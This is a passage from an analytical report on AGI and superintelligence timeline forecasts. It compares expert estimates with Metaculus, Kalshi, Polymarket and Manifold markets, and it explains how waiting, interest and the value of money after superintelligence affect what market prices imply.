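The meaning of "AGI" varies just as much. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said that it had been achieved, but according to R&D World, he meant an AI agent that could create a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Brockman's AGI would handle almost any intellectual task on a computer, but its abilities would be "jagged". Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, notes that current models solve complex mathematical problems yet fail at some very simple ones. A jagged AGI could arrive years before one that passes the panel's test, so Brockman and the panel may disagree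 less than their dates suggest.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus (2026), in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argue that people have weakened the term AGI. It originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, whereas newer definitions rely on benchmark scores or economically useful work. This criticism applies to claims that AGI has arrived, but it doesn't explain every early date. The Forecasting Research Institute also defines AGI by economically useful work, yet its experts still put it at 2050.

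### Different conditions and different months

Christiano's estimate applies only if development doesn't slow, and the panel's median year only if AGI arrives this century. Without these conditions, both forecasts would be later. OpenAI's March 2028 date is a goal, so we can't tell from it how likely the company thinks success is.

Headlines also often leave out the probability. The headline of *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) says that superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year. Someone who gives that a 10% chance and someone who gives it 60% could both agree with the headline.

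Forecasts also go out of date quickly. In 2023 Christiano gave 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040, according to Patel in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*. Even if he had a somewhat different milestone in mind, a one-in-three chance within a year is a very large change from those figures. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five groups of forecasters and found that all had shortened their estimates in recent years, but none seemed especially reliable.

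Agreement on the direction of change doesn't show that the newest dates are right. In *AI #194*, Zvi thinks people changed their forecasts too much after METR's report, partly because they hadn't changed them enough before. Musk's dates, by contrast, have moved later. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be smarter than any one person around the end of 2025, and in 2026 he made a similar prediction for the end of 2027.

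The panel answered its AGI question about six months before METR published its study. A new survey would probably give earlier dates, but perhaps not much earlier. Over the previous nine months, the experts' average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 rose only from 7.86 to 8.06, on a scale where 8 means an impact comparable to electricity's.

### Matching two forecasts

Christiano's one-year estimate is a one-in-three chance, so it should be compared with the date by which the experts also give a one-in-three chance. The apparent gap of about 23 years comes from comparing it with the experts' median of 2050.

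Their quartiles assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and their median probability for that is 80%. Multiplying 25%, 50% and 75% by 0.8 gives an overall chance of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. A straight line between the first two points reaches one in three in about 2046. These figures are approximate because the 80% and the dates are medians of separate answers.

Comparing the estimates also requires removing Christiano's condition that there is no large slowdown. If the chance of a slowdown large enough to rule out superintelligence within the year were 40%, his overall chance would be 0.6 × one-third, or 20%. The experts reach 20% in 2039.

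| Comparison | Christiano | Panel experts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates as usually reported | November 2027 | 2050 | 23 years |
| Date with a one-in-three chance | November 2027 | 2046 | 19 years |
| Date with a 20% chance, allowing for a slowdown | November 2027 | 2039 | 12 years |

The 40% chance of a slowdown is invented, and a smaller chance would leave a larger gap. The milestones also differ. Superintelligence is harder to reach than the panel's AGI, so Christiano should give AGI a higher chance by the same date, which widens the gap. But the panel's AGI must be on sale at a limited price and recognised as AGI by most panelists, so a system used only inside a company would not count. If meeting those conditions took another two years, the gap would shrink to about ten years.

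About half of the original gap therefore comes from how the forecasts are stated. The other half is real disagreement, although part of it may reflect evidence that appeared after the panel voted.

### The feedback loop and outside delays

People who follow AI closely give different estimates even when the question is nearly the same. A summary of an earlier newsletter by Clark, in *Import AI 453*, mentions a forecaster who had just doubled his probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028, to 30%. Clark's figure for a similar milestone by the same deadline was about 60%. The definitions and deadlines are too similar to explain much of the gap, so it probably reflects how much each expects AI to contribute to its own development.

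LeCun's more fundamental objection is that language models can't lead to human-like intelligence, so improving them faster won't produce it either. The usual reply is that they only need to do research well enough to find a design that can. LeCun's argument therefore holds only if language models can't make that discovery. The recent results in mathematics are evidence that they could, but not conclusive evidence, because a proof is much easier to check than a new theory of intelligence.

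The two camps don't divide neatly over physical limits. Clark and Marina Favaro, who heads Anthropic's research institute, wrote that chips, power grids and bandwidth may now constrain progress more than intelligence does, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down* (2026). Yet Clark still considers 2027 the more likely year for full RSI. He must expect either that the limits will ease in time or that software can improve a great deal despite them.

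Slow adoption matters more for AI's effects on society than for when it arrives. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that AI will spread gradually, as earlier technologies did, unless something like RSI causes a sudden break. He also thinks that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. Someone could accept both points and still expect a SAR in 2027. Slow adoption is more likely to delay the panel's AGI date, because its test requires a product priced under a set limit.

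Better arguments would probably not remove all of the spread. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in forecasts across all questions came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

### Estimates of takeoff alone

Most of the dates in the table are for AGI or for the automation of AI research, and few forecasters say how long superintelligence would take after that. Lifland is one of the few who do, giving a 30% chance that it arrives within one year of the automated coder and a 60% chance within three.

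Christiano thinks the world could get ten years of AI progress in one year. thezvi expects a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to lead quickly to top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) or superintelligence. Neither gives a probability for a particular length of takeoff.

In August, Clark (2026) guessed in *Import AI 469* that AI would match people by mid-2027 on DiG-bench, a test of making discoveries in games. Clark also expected RSI to begin seriously around then, so this estimate dates the start of a takeoff, not its end.

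The Forecasting Research Institute has come closest to asking a panel how long an AI-driven explosion of capabilities would last. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes questions about whether AI-driven research will cause such an explosion. They covered AI research, company valuations, hiring and infrastructure, which could show whether an explosion was under way but not how long it would last. The panel's median of 2050 is for AGI, so its median for superintelligence should be later, by an unknown amount.

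### Selection and incentives

People who expect powerful AI soon are more likely to join an AI company or study AI's risks, so agreement among people in those jobs is weaker evidence than agreement among randomly chosen experts. But they may also know things that outsiders don't. Hot Air's *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?* (2026) quotes Patel's account of an Anthropic employee who expected AI to beat people at AI research within nine months. The employee cited inside information but wouldn't say what it was. Outsiders can't check the claim, though METR's study makes it less far-fetched.

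Companies can also profit from early dates. According to Outlook Business, Marcus dismissed Anthropic's talk of a pause as "cost-free" rhetoric ahead of its share offering. He argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that people who warn of imminent AGI have given AI companies free publicity. But companies can also have an incentive to describe their progress cautiously. METR found that Anthropic's public risk report in August understated how much the company's research was accelerating.

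Sceptics have interests too. LeCun's company has raised $1.03 billion to develop an alternative to language models, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. He benefits if investors believe that language models are a dead end, although he held that view before he founded the company. Marcus has an audience that expects scepticism from him. But he has twice offered to bet Musk a million dollars, so he was willing to lose money if he was wrong. Musk didn't respond.

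A forecaster's stated motive is a reason to look for independent evidence, but it doesn't show that the forecast is false. Exact probabilities help, but a single outcome tests them only weakly. Suppose a reader thinks Christiano's one-in-three estimate is as likely to be right as the view that superintelligence within a year is practically impossible. If development doesn't slow and superintelligence doesn't arrive in that year, the reader's confidence in Christiano's estimate should fall only from 50% to 40%.

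## What do prediction markets and forecasting platforms say?

As of 26 October 2026, the median forecasts on Metaculus were September 2027 for a weak form of AGI and about 28 months from weak AGI to superintelligence. Both forecasts have very wide ranges. Kalshi and Polymarket, where people bet real money, are less informative because their AGI contracts pay out on what a company announces rather than on what its AI can do.

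### The gap between weak AGI and superintelligence

Metaculus has collected forecasts of the length of takeoff since May 2020. Matthew Barnett wrote the first question, *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2020), on the time from weak AGI to a superintelligent "oracle", an AI that only has to answer questions. In December 2021, a user called casens added *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021), on the time from weak AGI to the first superintelligent AI. To count, that AI must be able to do anything people could do in 2021 at least as well as the best person in each field, either by itself or through machines it designs. Examples in the criteria include professional sport, cooking and Nobel-worthy research.

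This is a harder test than the usual definition of superintelligence, which covers only intellectual work. An AI could be far ahead of every scientist and still fail the test because its robots lost at football, so the period being measured would continue.

| Milestone after weak AGI | Date of figures | Median (months) | Quartiles (months) | Beyond upper limit | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
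| Superintelligent AI | October 2024 | 48 | – | – | – |
| Superintelligent AI | November 2024 | 42.2 | 12.1–141.6 | 10.7% | 283 |
| Superintelligent AI | July 2025 | 29.9 | 8.2–120 | 12.1% | 320 |
| Superintelligent AI | Late October 2025 | 32.6 to 32.8 | 9.5–135 | – | 332 |
| Superintelligent AI | 26 October 2026 | 28.1 | 8.5–117 | – | 357 |
| Oracle | December 2024 | 19.7 | 4.5–119 | 16.1% | 231 |
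| Oracle | March 2025 | 19.1 | 5.0–97.8 | 14.6% | 233 |
| Oracle | October 2025 | 22.4 | 5.0–159 | – | 240 |
| Oracle | November 2025 | 21.2 | – | – | 239 |

The upper limit is 50 years for superintelligent AI and 30 years for the oracle. So in July 2025 the combined forecast gave about a one-in-eight chance that superintelligence would take more than 50 years to follow weak AGI.

On Metaculus, the median for superintelligent AI was 48 months in October 2024. It fell by 18 months in less than a year and has barely moved since. The quartiles in October 2026 were almost the same as in July 2025, although AI improved a great deal in between. Perhaps forecasters saw nothing that changed their view of takeoff, or perhaps few of them looked at the question again. Only 37 people joined it in those fifteen months, and some who answered years ago may never have returned to it.

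The middle half of the Metaculus forecast runs from eight and a half months to almost ten years. Interpolating between the quartiles on a logarithmic scale gives roughly a one-in-three chance of a gap shorter than a year and a 54% chance of one shorter than three years. In December 2025, Lifland's estimates for the same periods were 30% and 60%. However, he counted from the automated coder, which is probably a later starting point than weak AGI, and he didn't require the AI to win at sport. Since the Metaculus question therefore probably covers more progress, the similar numbers suggest that its forecasters expect a somewhat faster takeoff than he did.

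The oracle should arrive no later than the superintelligent AI, since an AI that beats the best people at everything can also beat them at answering questions. The medians on Metaculus are in this order, but in October 2025 the upper quartile was higher for the oracle (159 months, on the question by casens) than for superintelligent AI (135 months). About 90 fewer people had answered the oracle question, so the most likely explanation is that the two forecasts come from different groups of people. The oracle's median stayed between 19 and 23 months throughout the period and was 21.2 months in November 2025.

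### Two dates for AGI

Metaculus defines weak AGI by four tests. A system must pass a short Turing test, in which judges converse with it and try to tell it from a person. It must resolve ambiguous pronouns in sentences designed to confuse computers, and do well on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from pictures of the pages. It must also explore all 24 rooms of the 1980s video game Montezuma's Revenge. The Decoder stresses that one system must have all these skills. Matuschak's notes reproduce wording meant to prevent anyone from simply combining four specialised programs. For example, the system should be able to explain its reasoning on a test question.

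A second question, on the first "general AI system", has harder tests. They include a two-hour Turing test with images and sound, exam questions across many subjects, programming problems, and building a detailed model car from written instructions, which requires a robot.

| Date of forecast | Weak AGI (median) | General AI (median) |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 2 October 2027 | – |
| October 2025 | 27 September 2027 | June 2033 |
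| 20 March 2026 | 11 April 2028 | – |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | October 2032 |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

About 1,800 people have answered the question on weak AGI and about 1,900 the one on general AI, many more than have answered the questions on the gap. The March figure comes from Longterm Wiki's copy of the Metaculus feed.

Over the nine months from October 2025 to July 2026, the forecast date for weak AGI moved eleven months later, so by this measure AGI was getting no closer. Over the next three months, that date moved almost a year earlier, and the date for general AI moved about two years earlier. METR's study of Anthropic can't explain these shifts, because METR hadn't yet published it.

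The weak AGI median has made larger jumps than this. An older article in The Decoder reported that the median moved from October 2042 to January 2026 within about a year. January 2026 has since passed, and the question was still open in October.

Metaculus's weak AGI question is still open, even though AI now solves mathematics far beyond the SAT. This is partly because the question's title requires someone to devise, test and publicly announce the system, and an AI company gains little from running its best model through an old Atari game under Metaculus's conditions. In October 2026, the lower quartile of the forecast was 23 September 2026, which had already passed. Taken literally, this means forecasters gave about a 25% chance that a qualifying system had been announced by then and Metaculus hadn't yet settled the question. But some of them may not have updated their forecasts.

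This also affects the gap questions. If weak AGI is recognised late because nobody runs the tests, the gap is measured from a later date and looks shorter, even if AI improves no faster.

Adding the 28.1 months to the weak AGI date gives January 2030 for superintelligence. That is ten months before the median date for general AI, although beating the best people at every task is harder than building a model car. Adding medians gives only a rough date, and this one is probably too early. But the mismatch was larger a year before, when the same sum gave June 2030 and the general AI question gave June 2033. The 357 people who forecast the gap may be more optimistic about AI than the 1,900 who forecast general AI. Either way, the Metaculus forecasts don't give one consistent date for superintelligence.

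Metaculus's date for general AI is also about twenty years earlier than the Forecasting Research Institute's expert median of 2050. Much of the gap exists because the institute's test is far more demanding, while Metaculus only requires an AI to pass a fixed list of exercises.

A Manifold user who thought the Metaculus list might be too easy opened a market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, on whether the system that passes will deserve to be called AGI. It stood at 76% with seven traders. The user will settle it by deciding whether they feel comfortable calling the system AGI, so the 76% is a forecast of one person's opinion. The market is still a reasonable warning about the general AI date.

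Metaculus users have also made forecasts for five years after AGI. Their median forecasts are that the world economy will grow 7.4% a year, with quartiles of 3.4% and 11.6%, and that about 40% of Americans will be in work. Growth of 7.4% would be extraordinary, but it is less than most people imagine for a world where superintelligence arrived more than two years earlier. Only 35 people answered the growth question and 28 the one on employment.

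### Contracts on what a company announces

Kalshi has listed contracts on whether OpenAI will announce AGI and on whether any company will. The prices below are from spring 2026, and those in the right-hand column are from 28 March.

| Deadline | OpenAI announces AGI | Any company announces AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2027 | 15% | – |
| Before 2028 | 26% | – |
| Before April 2028 | – | 51% |
| Before July 2028 | – | 48% |
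| Before 2029 | – | 56% |
| Before 2030 | 44% | 57% |
| Before 2031 | – | 62% |

Both contracts have very short rules. One, offered by the cryptocurrency wallet Solflare, pays out if OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI by the end of 2029, with OpenAI itself as the verifying source, according to Solflare's page *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* The other, described in PredictMarketCap's *Will any company announce that it has achieved Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, requires an official announcement by any public or private company after the market opened.

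Neither set of rules defines AGI, so the company that makes the announcement can choose its own definition. A company using a definition as loose as Jensen Huang's could settle the second contract at any time. The contracts could also expire worthless even if a company had a very capable system, because it might keep quiet for commercial reasons or for fear of regulation.

The shape of the curve also suggests that traders are mainly unsure whether any company will be willing to make the announcement. They gave a 51% chance of one within about two years, but only another 11 points for the almost three years after that. If the prices were mainly about the technology, one would expect the chance to keep climbing as AI improves, rather than level off.

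The later contracts may also be thinly traded. An announcement before April 2028 is also an announcement before July 2028, so the July contract can't be worth less than the April one, yet it was priced three points lower. At the displayed prices, a trader could buy "yes" for July at 48 cents and "no" for April at 49 cents. At least one of the two must pay a dollar, so the trader would make at least three cents on the 97 spent. In a busy market, somebody would take that profit within minutes. Here the gain is about 3% before fees, the money would be tied up for two years, and traders may not have been able to buy at the displayed prices.

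Polymarket's version, *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?*, opened on 28 October 2025 and has slightly wider rules. An announcement by OpenAI or "an official representative of the company" is enough, and a consensus of credible reporting can also decide the outcome. Greg Brockman, as OpenAI's president, is presumably an official representative, so a sentence from him in an interview might count.

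ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* gives the contract's price as 14% when traders had exchanged about $69,000, and 12% in early June 2026. ClearMarket, a site that grades the wording of contracts, classes this one as having multiple sources and no tie-break. The rules don't specify whose reading would count if Brockman made an ambiguous remark and newspapers disagreed about what he meant. The dispute would go to UMA, an outside arbitration system in which holders of a cryptocurrency token vote on the result.

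An earlier contract was on whether OpenAI would make an announcement in 2025. OpenAI made none, and "yes" was trading at a tenth of a cent by the end, according to Struct. A contract like this loses value as its deadline approaches if nothing happens, so the fall from 14% to 12% in the 2026 version needn't mean that anyone became more sceptical about AI.

### Manifold's markets on an intelligence explosion

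Manifold's markets come closest to the subject, because its users are willing to bet on vague questions. The market *Will there be an intelligence explosion before 2035?* stood at 78% in October 2025, with 15 traders. It resolves as "yes" if there is strong evidence that AI has passed AGI and entered a rapid cycle of self-improvement that takes it far beyond human abilities in most fields, with profound effects on society. AI needn't have reached superintelligence by 2035, but it must clearly be on the way there. A brief lead over people followed by a plateau doesn't count.

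The market's criteria describe the explosion in detail but are less strict about who causes it. Fully autonomous self-improvement "is not a strict requirement", and one example is a series of models that are each more intelligent than whoever built the previous one. The market could therefore resolve as "yes" even if people did a good part of the research, so the 78% is a price for something milder than full RSI. Somebody will also have to judge what counts as strong evidence or a consensus of experts.

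In the market *When will a fast take-off scenario occur?*, a fast takeoff means the creation of superintelligence within six months of the first AGI, with major social, political or environmental disruption in the same six months. The market had 20 traders in February 2026. They put the probability of a fast takeoff at 20% before 2030 and 8% before 2027.

On Metaculus, the lower quartile for the gap is eight and a half months, so a gap of under six months has a chance of somewhat less than 25%. Manifold's 20% is for a narrower event, because it also requires AGI to arrive before 2030 and society to be disrupted almost at once. If AGI had a two-in-three chance of arriving in time, Manifold's figure would imply a 30% chance of a fast takeoff once it did. The Manifold market had only 20 traders, so the difference between the two platforms means little. Its prices for takeoff before 2030 and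 for takeoff later or never added up to 104%, and its odds were slightly higher for "before 2025" than for "before 2026", when both dates had already passed.

Another user tried to avoid relying on one person's judgement altogether in a Manifold market on whether superintelligence will follow AGI within six months. Monthly polls of the site's users decide the outcome. The count starts in the first month when most respondents say weak AGI exists and ends when most say weak superintelligence exists. The market resolves as "no" if seven months or more have passed.

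The polls don't define "weak AGI" or "superintelligence", except to say that the AI need not be able to act on the physical world. When the market opened in 2024, a third of respondents already thought weak AGI existed, and the trend pointed to a majority by February 2025. Such a poll measures when people start using a word, which may have little to do with takeoff. Musk and LeCun, looking at the same systems, disagreed in November 2026 about whether superintelligence had arrived. Users with a stake in the outcome can presumably vote too.

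### How much money is involved

None of the Kalshi or Polymarket contracts described here mentions superintelligence, and the markets that do mention it use play money. Traders have bet very little real money even on AGI.

| Subject | Exchange | Amount traded | By |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI announces AGI before 2027 | Polymarket | $78,000 | June 2026 |
| OpenAI announces AGI in 2025 | Polymarket | $358,000 | Expiry |
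| Anthropic has the best model at the end of June | Polymarket | $1.82 million | June 2026 |
| Timing of Anthropic's share offering | Polymarket | $6 million | 28 October 2026 |
| Which company has the best model | Kalshi | Over $8.7 million | 14 August 2026 |
| US midterm elections | Both | $1.48 billion | 3 November 2026 |

According to figures from Struct, a contract on whether Anthropic would have the best model at the end of one month drew 23 times as much trading as the AGI contract had in seven months. The Korea Times' *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO* (2026) puts the total for all markets on Anthropic's share offering in the tens of millions of dollars. Drew's *When Will We Reach AGI* reports that bets on one OpenAI model reached nearly $10 million. These questions settle within weeks or months, so traders get their money back much sooner than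 from a contract on 2030.

Trading volume also overstates how much money supports a price, because it counts the same dollar each time it changes hands. Struct lists 504 traders in the AGI contract in June but only $9,139 of liquidity, roughly the money available to take the other side of a new bet. A few thousand dollars could probably have moved the price a long way. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a Washington non-profit, found that relatively small bets can shift even political markets, according to The Straits Times' *Prediction markets face US midterms test as election bets soar* (2026). The exchanges reply that prices correct quickly after a large bet. That is plausible for a Senate race with $67 million on it, but much less so for a contract that only a few hundred people have ever traded.

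Small markets can still be informative if well-informed people trade in them. Drew describes AI companies scrambling to stop employees from betting on confidential information, and an OpenAI employee could well know about an AGI announcement before anyone else. A sudden jump in the OpenAI contracts would therefore be worth noticing, but only as a sign that an announcement was coming.

### METR's study and the chance of a pause

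METR published its study of Anthropic on 5 November 2026, ten days after the latest Metaculus medians given here, so those medians don't reflect it. The AI Futures Project's move to 2027 came after the study. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), which tracks dated predictions about AI, listed the study as evidence on two of them, a superhuman coder by 2027 and Metaculus's date for weak AGI.

Research speed is only loosely linked to weak AGI. Faster research at Anthropic doesn't make an Atari game or an entrance exam much easier, and it has even less effect on whether OpenAI says the word "AGI". A study of research speed should affect forecasts on the gap question more. If the median there stays near 28 months well into 2027, either the forecasters doubt that METR's result will last or they have stopped paying attention.

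On 10 October 2026, Polymarket traders put a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training by the end of the month, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026). The article noted that the idea had been considered fringe a few months earlier. In July, Faster, Please!'s *Yes, fear of self-improving AI might actually lead to a slowdown* had suggested that prediction markets pointed to a possible slowdown. Its author favours faster AI progress and had long doubted that governments would do much to delay it.

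That 40% isn't a sound estimate of the chance of a slowdown in a forecast like Christiano's, because the contract concerned one company over three weeks and his condition concerns development as a whole over a year. The estimate also depends heavily on what counts as a pause. Anthropic's decision in November to postpone its next large training run came after the deadline and might not have qualified anyway, since the run hadn't started.

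Metaculus's AGI questions have no such condition, so their dates should already account for the risk of a slowdown. Their median dates were the earliest in the table in the same month that traders put the chance of a pause at Anthropic at nearly 50%. Metaculus forecasters apparently expected any pause to be short or not to stop other companies.

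## How do prices become probabilities and timelines?

If a contract that pays a dollar when a football team wins on Saturday trades at 20 cents, traders on average think the team has about a 20% chance. A 20-cent contract on superintelligence before 2031 is harder to interpret, because its traders probably disagree far more and may have to wait years for their money, and because superintelligence itself could change what a dollar is worth.

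### When a price equals the average belief

A market has a single price even when its traders disagree, and that price need not equal their average belief. In *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, Manski (2006) worked out what can be inferred about traders' beliefs from a price if every trader bets a fixed budget on whichever side looks profitable.

Suppose "yes" costs 20 cents and "no" costs 80 cents. A dollar then buys five "yes" contracts or one and a quarter "no" contracts. Every "yes" needs a matching "no", so the two sides balance only if four times as much money goes into "no". At a price of 20 cents, therefore, the people who think the chance is above 20% control exactly 20% of the money. If B is the price and q is a trader's belief, Manski's condition is:

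B = share of the money held by traders with q > B

You can't tell from the price how far above or below 20% the traders' beliefs are. If a fifth of them think the chance is barely above 20% and the rest think the event is impossible, the average belief is about 4%. If a fifth are certain of the event and the rest think its chance is just below 20%, the average is about 36%. In general, at a price of B, the average belief can lie anywhere between B² and 2B − B². At 50 cents, it can be anywhere from 25% to 75%.

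This could matter a lot for superintelligence, which some people consider imminent and others dismiss. Suppose sceptics hold 80% of the money and give it a 5% chance, while enthusiasts hold the other 20% of the money. In Manski's model, the price is 20 cents whether the enthusiasts give it a 25% chance or a 95% chance. The average belief is 9% in the first case and 23% in the second.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that this is a worst case, because most traders don't stake everything on a small disagreement. In their basic model, traders value each percentage gain in wealth equally, which economists call log utility. Such a trader buys:

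contracts = wealth × (belief − price) / (price × (1 − price))

At a price of 20 cents, someone with $1,000 who believes the chance is 30% buys 625 contracts for $125. Someone with the same wealth who believes it is 40% buys twice as many. Because each bet grows in proportion to the gap between the trader's belief and the price, strong beliefs count for more than mild ones, and the price settles at the average belief, weighted by wealth. In the example with the enthusiasts, the price would be 9 cents in the first case and 23 cents in the second.

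With other attitudes to risk, the price and the average belief differ, but usually not by much. When Wolfers and Zitzewitz simulated traders whose beliefs were spread evenly over ten percentage points, the price was typically within one point of the average. They also compared prices on a real-money exchange with estimates from a contest in which about 1,300 players per game estimated each American football team's chance of winning. The prices were close to the players' average, though slightly further from 50 cents.

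Beliefs about superintelligence are probably more scattered than beliefs about football. A better comparison may be a survey that Wolfers and Zitzewitz also used, in which consumers estimated the chance that shares would rise by at least 10% in a year. The answers averaged 31%, with a standard deviation of 25 points, and the price simulated from them depended heavily on how cautious the traders were. Wolfers and Zitzewitz warn that prices are less reliable when they are near zero or a dollar, when beliefs vary especially widely, and when something limits trading. Markets on advanced AI often have at least two of these problems.

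Weighting beliefs by wealth can make a price more accurate if good forecasters get richer over time. But a contract on a distant milestone pays nothing until it settles, so traders must have made their money some other way, which may have little to do with how well they judge AI.

The log-utility result also assumes that the event affects traders' wealth only through their bets. That is reasonable for a football game but not for superintelligence. Neither model includes the cost of waiting years for a payout.

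### What waiting does to a price

Suppose a contract settles in four years, a trader can earn 4% a year elsewhere, and the exchange pays no interest on her stake. A dollar in four years is worth 85.5 cents to her today, because 85.5 cents invested at 4% would grow to a dollar by then.

She thinks the event has a 10% chance, so to her "yes" is worth 10% of 85.5 cents, or about 8.5 cents, and "no" is worth the other 90%, or about 77 cents. Since "yes" and "no" together cost a dollar, "no" costs less than 77 cents only when "yes" costs more than about 23 cents. If "yes" costs between 8.5 and 23 cents, she does better by leaving her money where it is.

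If p is her belief and D is today's value of a dollar paid at settlement, she stays out of the market whenever the price of "yes" is between:

p × D and 1 − (1 − p) × D

The width of this no-trade range is 1 − D, which is 14.5 cents here whatever she believes.

The price of "yes" can stay as high as about 14.5 cents even if everyone thinks the event is impossible. A sceptic who bought "no" at 86 cents would be sure of a dollar in four years, but the investment paying 4% would give her slightly more. Sceptics wouldn't buy "yes" at that price, but if a few people pushed the price up for fun, sceptics would have no financial reason to push it back down.

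The exchanges have reduced this problem by paying interest. In mid-November 2026, Kalshi was paying 3.5% a year on cash and open positions, valuing the positions at their last traded prices. Polymarket was paying 4% in early December, but only in certain markets. Its list of eligible markets from March 2026 had 13 entries, all about politics or international affairs, so a trader in one of its AI contracts would have earned no interest under that list.

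| Interest on the stake | Trader who believes 10% buys "yes" below | She buys "no" when "yes" is above | Highest "yes" price that can survive if everyone thinks the event is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5 cents | 23 cents | 14.5 cents |
| 3.5%, Kalshi's rate | 9.8 cents | 11.7 cents | 1.9 cents |
| 4%, Polymarket's rate in eligible markets | 10 cents | 10 cents | 0 cents |

The table again assumes a 4% return elsewhere, and that the exchange's rate lasts for four years, although both exchanges can change their rates at any time. Under these assumptions, waiting costs about half a percentage point a year on Kalshi. But Kalshi pays interest only to US users with an average monthly balance of at least $250. The wide range in the first row applies to anyone else, and to a trader who expects to earn 7.5% elsewhere.

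Borrowing could reduce the cost further. In September 2026 Kalshi asked its federal regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, to let certain users trade with borrowed money (Keely 2026, *Kalshi Seeks CFTC OK For Event Contract Margin Trading*). Only some contracts would qualify (Hoffman 2026, *Kalshi to allow trading on borrowed funds*). A sceptic could then bet against an overpriced contract without tying up the full stake, but borrowing would be worthwhile only if the loan cost less than her own money could earn elsewhere.

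Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, measured how the wait for a payout affects prices on Polymarket. In a market on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025, "no" cost around 96 cents for months, so "yes" cost around 4 cents. The 4-cent price needn't mean that traders gave the Second Coming a 4% chance, because a buyer of "no" earned only about 4.2% for locking up money for most of a year.

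To separate the effect of waiting from the effect of doubt on prices, Gebele and Matthes looked for contracts in which one side had stayed at 90 cents or more for a week and never reversed sharply. They used the highest prices at each length of wait to estimate the yearly return that traders demand. The average was between 3.06% and 6.89%, depending on how strictly they selected them. Any remaining doubt about the outcome in those prices would make the estimates too high.

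Near-certain contracts looked more underpriced the longer they had left to run, and correcting for the wait until payout removed between 48% and 88% of that pattern. Near-certain contracts traded closer to a dollar on Kalshi, as expected, since Kalshi pays interest, but the two exchanges also differ in many other ways.

The correction divides the price by D. This works for a near-certain outcome but can mislead badly for a long shot. For the four-year contract, dividing a "yes" price of 15 cents by 0.855 gives a probability of 17.5%. Doing the same with the matching "no" price of 85 cents gives 99.4%, which leaves only 0.6% for the event. The two answers conflict because "yes" and "no" can't both trade at a discount. Polymarket lets anyone exchange one of each for a dollar at any time, so the two prices have to add up to about a dollar.

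A price of 15 cents is therefore consistent with everyone believing that the probability is some value between 0.6% and 17.5%. For an unlikely event far in the future, the lower part of that range deserves more weight than the price suggests, because traders must lock up 85 cents to bet against an overpriced "yes" but only 15 cents to buy an underpriced one.

Prices also drift without any news as settlement approaches. If everyone thinks an event is impossible, the highest "yes" price that can persist falls from 14.5 cents four years before settlement to 3.8 cents one year before. A newspaper might mistake such a fall for growing scepticism about AI.

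### What a dollar is worth after superintelligence

Suppose a trader thinks superintelligence has a 20% chance of arriving by the deadline, and that a dollar would be worth half as much to her if it did. Ignoring the wait for the payout, the most she would pay for a "yes" share that pays $1 is about 11 cents. At that price, she has a 20% chance of gaining 89 cents, which would be worth 44 cents to her, and an 80% chance of losing 11 cents. Weighted by their probabilities, the gain and the loss are each worth about 9 cents to her.

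If w is the value of a dollar after the event, compared with its value otherwise, her break-even price is:

price = p × w / (p × w + 1 − p)

Superintelligence could push w below 1 by making most goods very cheap, or by making the trader so rich through her other investments that another dollar hardly matters. For example, someone who already owns a lot of AI shares has less use for a bet that pays out in the same circumstances.

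But w could also be above 1. A programmer who expects to lose his job might value the payout more than usual and buy "yes" as insurance. So might someone who expects capital to earn exceptional returns just after the event. If a dollar would be worth twice as much to a trader if the event happened, he would pay up to 33 cents for a "yes" contract even if he gave the event only a 20% chance.

| Value of a dollar after the event (w) | Price if the probability is 20% | Probability if the price is 20 cents |
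|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6 cents | 50% |
| 0.5 | 11 cents | 33% |
| 1 | 20 cents | 20% |
| 2 | 33 cents | 11% |

These values of w are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. In a market with both kinds of trader, the price depends on how much money each kind has and how willing each is to bet it. Readers therefore can't confidently correct a price for this effect, even if they know which way they themselves would lean.

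In the extreme case, w is zero because nobody can collect, perhaps because the exchange has collapsed or everyone is dead. Suppose the 20% consists of a 15% chance that superintelligence arrives and the exchange pays as usual, and a 5% chance that it arrives and nobody can collect. A trader can ignore the second possibility because neither side of the bet pays. "Yes" wins in 15 of the remaining 95 percentage points, so the price is about 16 cents. If a dollar is also worth only half as much when superintelligence arrives and the exchange pays, the price falls to under 9 cents.

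If nobody could collect after superintelligence, a "yes" contract would be worthless however likely the event was. Anyone who sold one would keep the money and never have to pay out. A low price on a catastrophe that would destroy the exchange is therefore not evidence that the catastrophe is unlikely.

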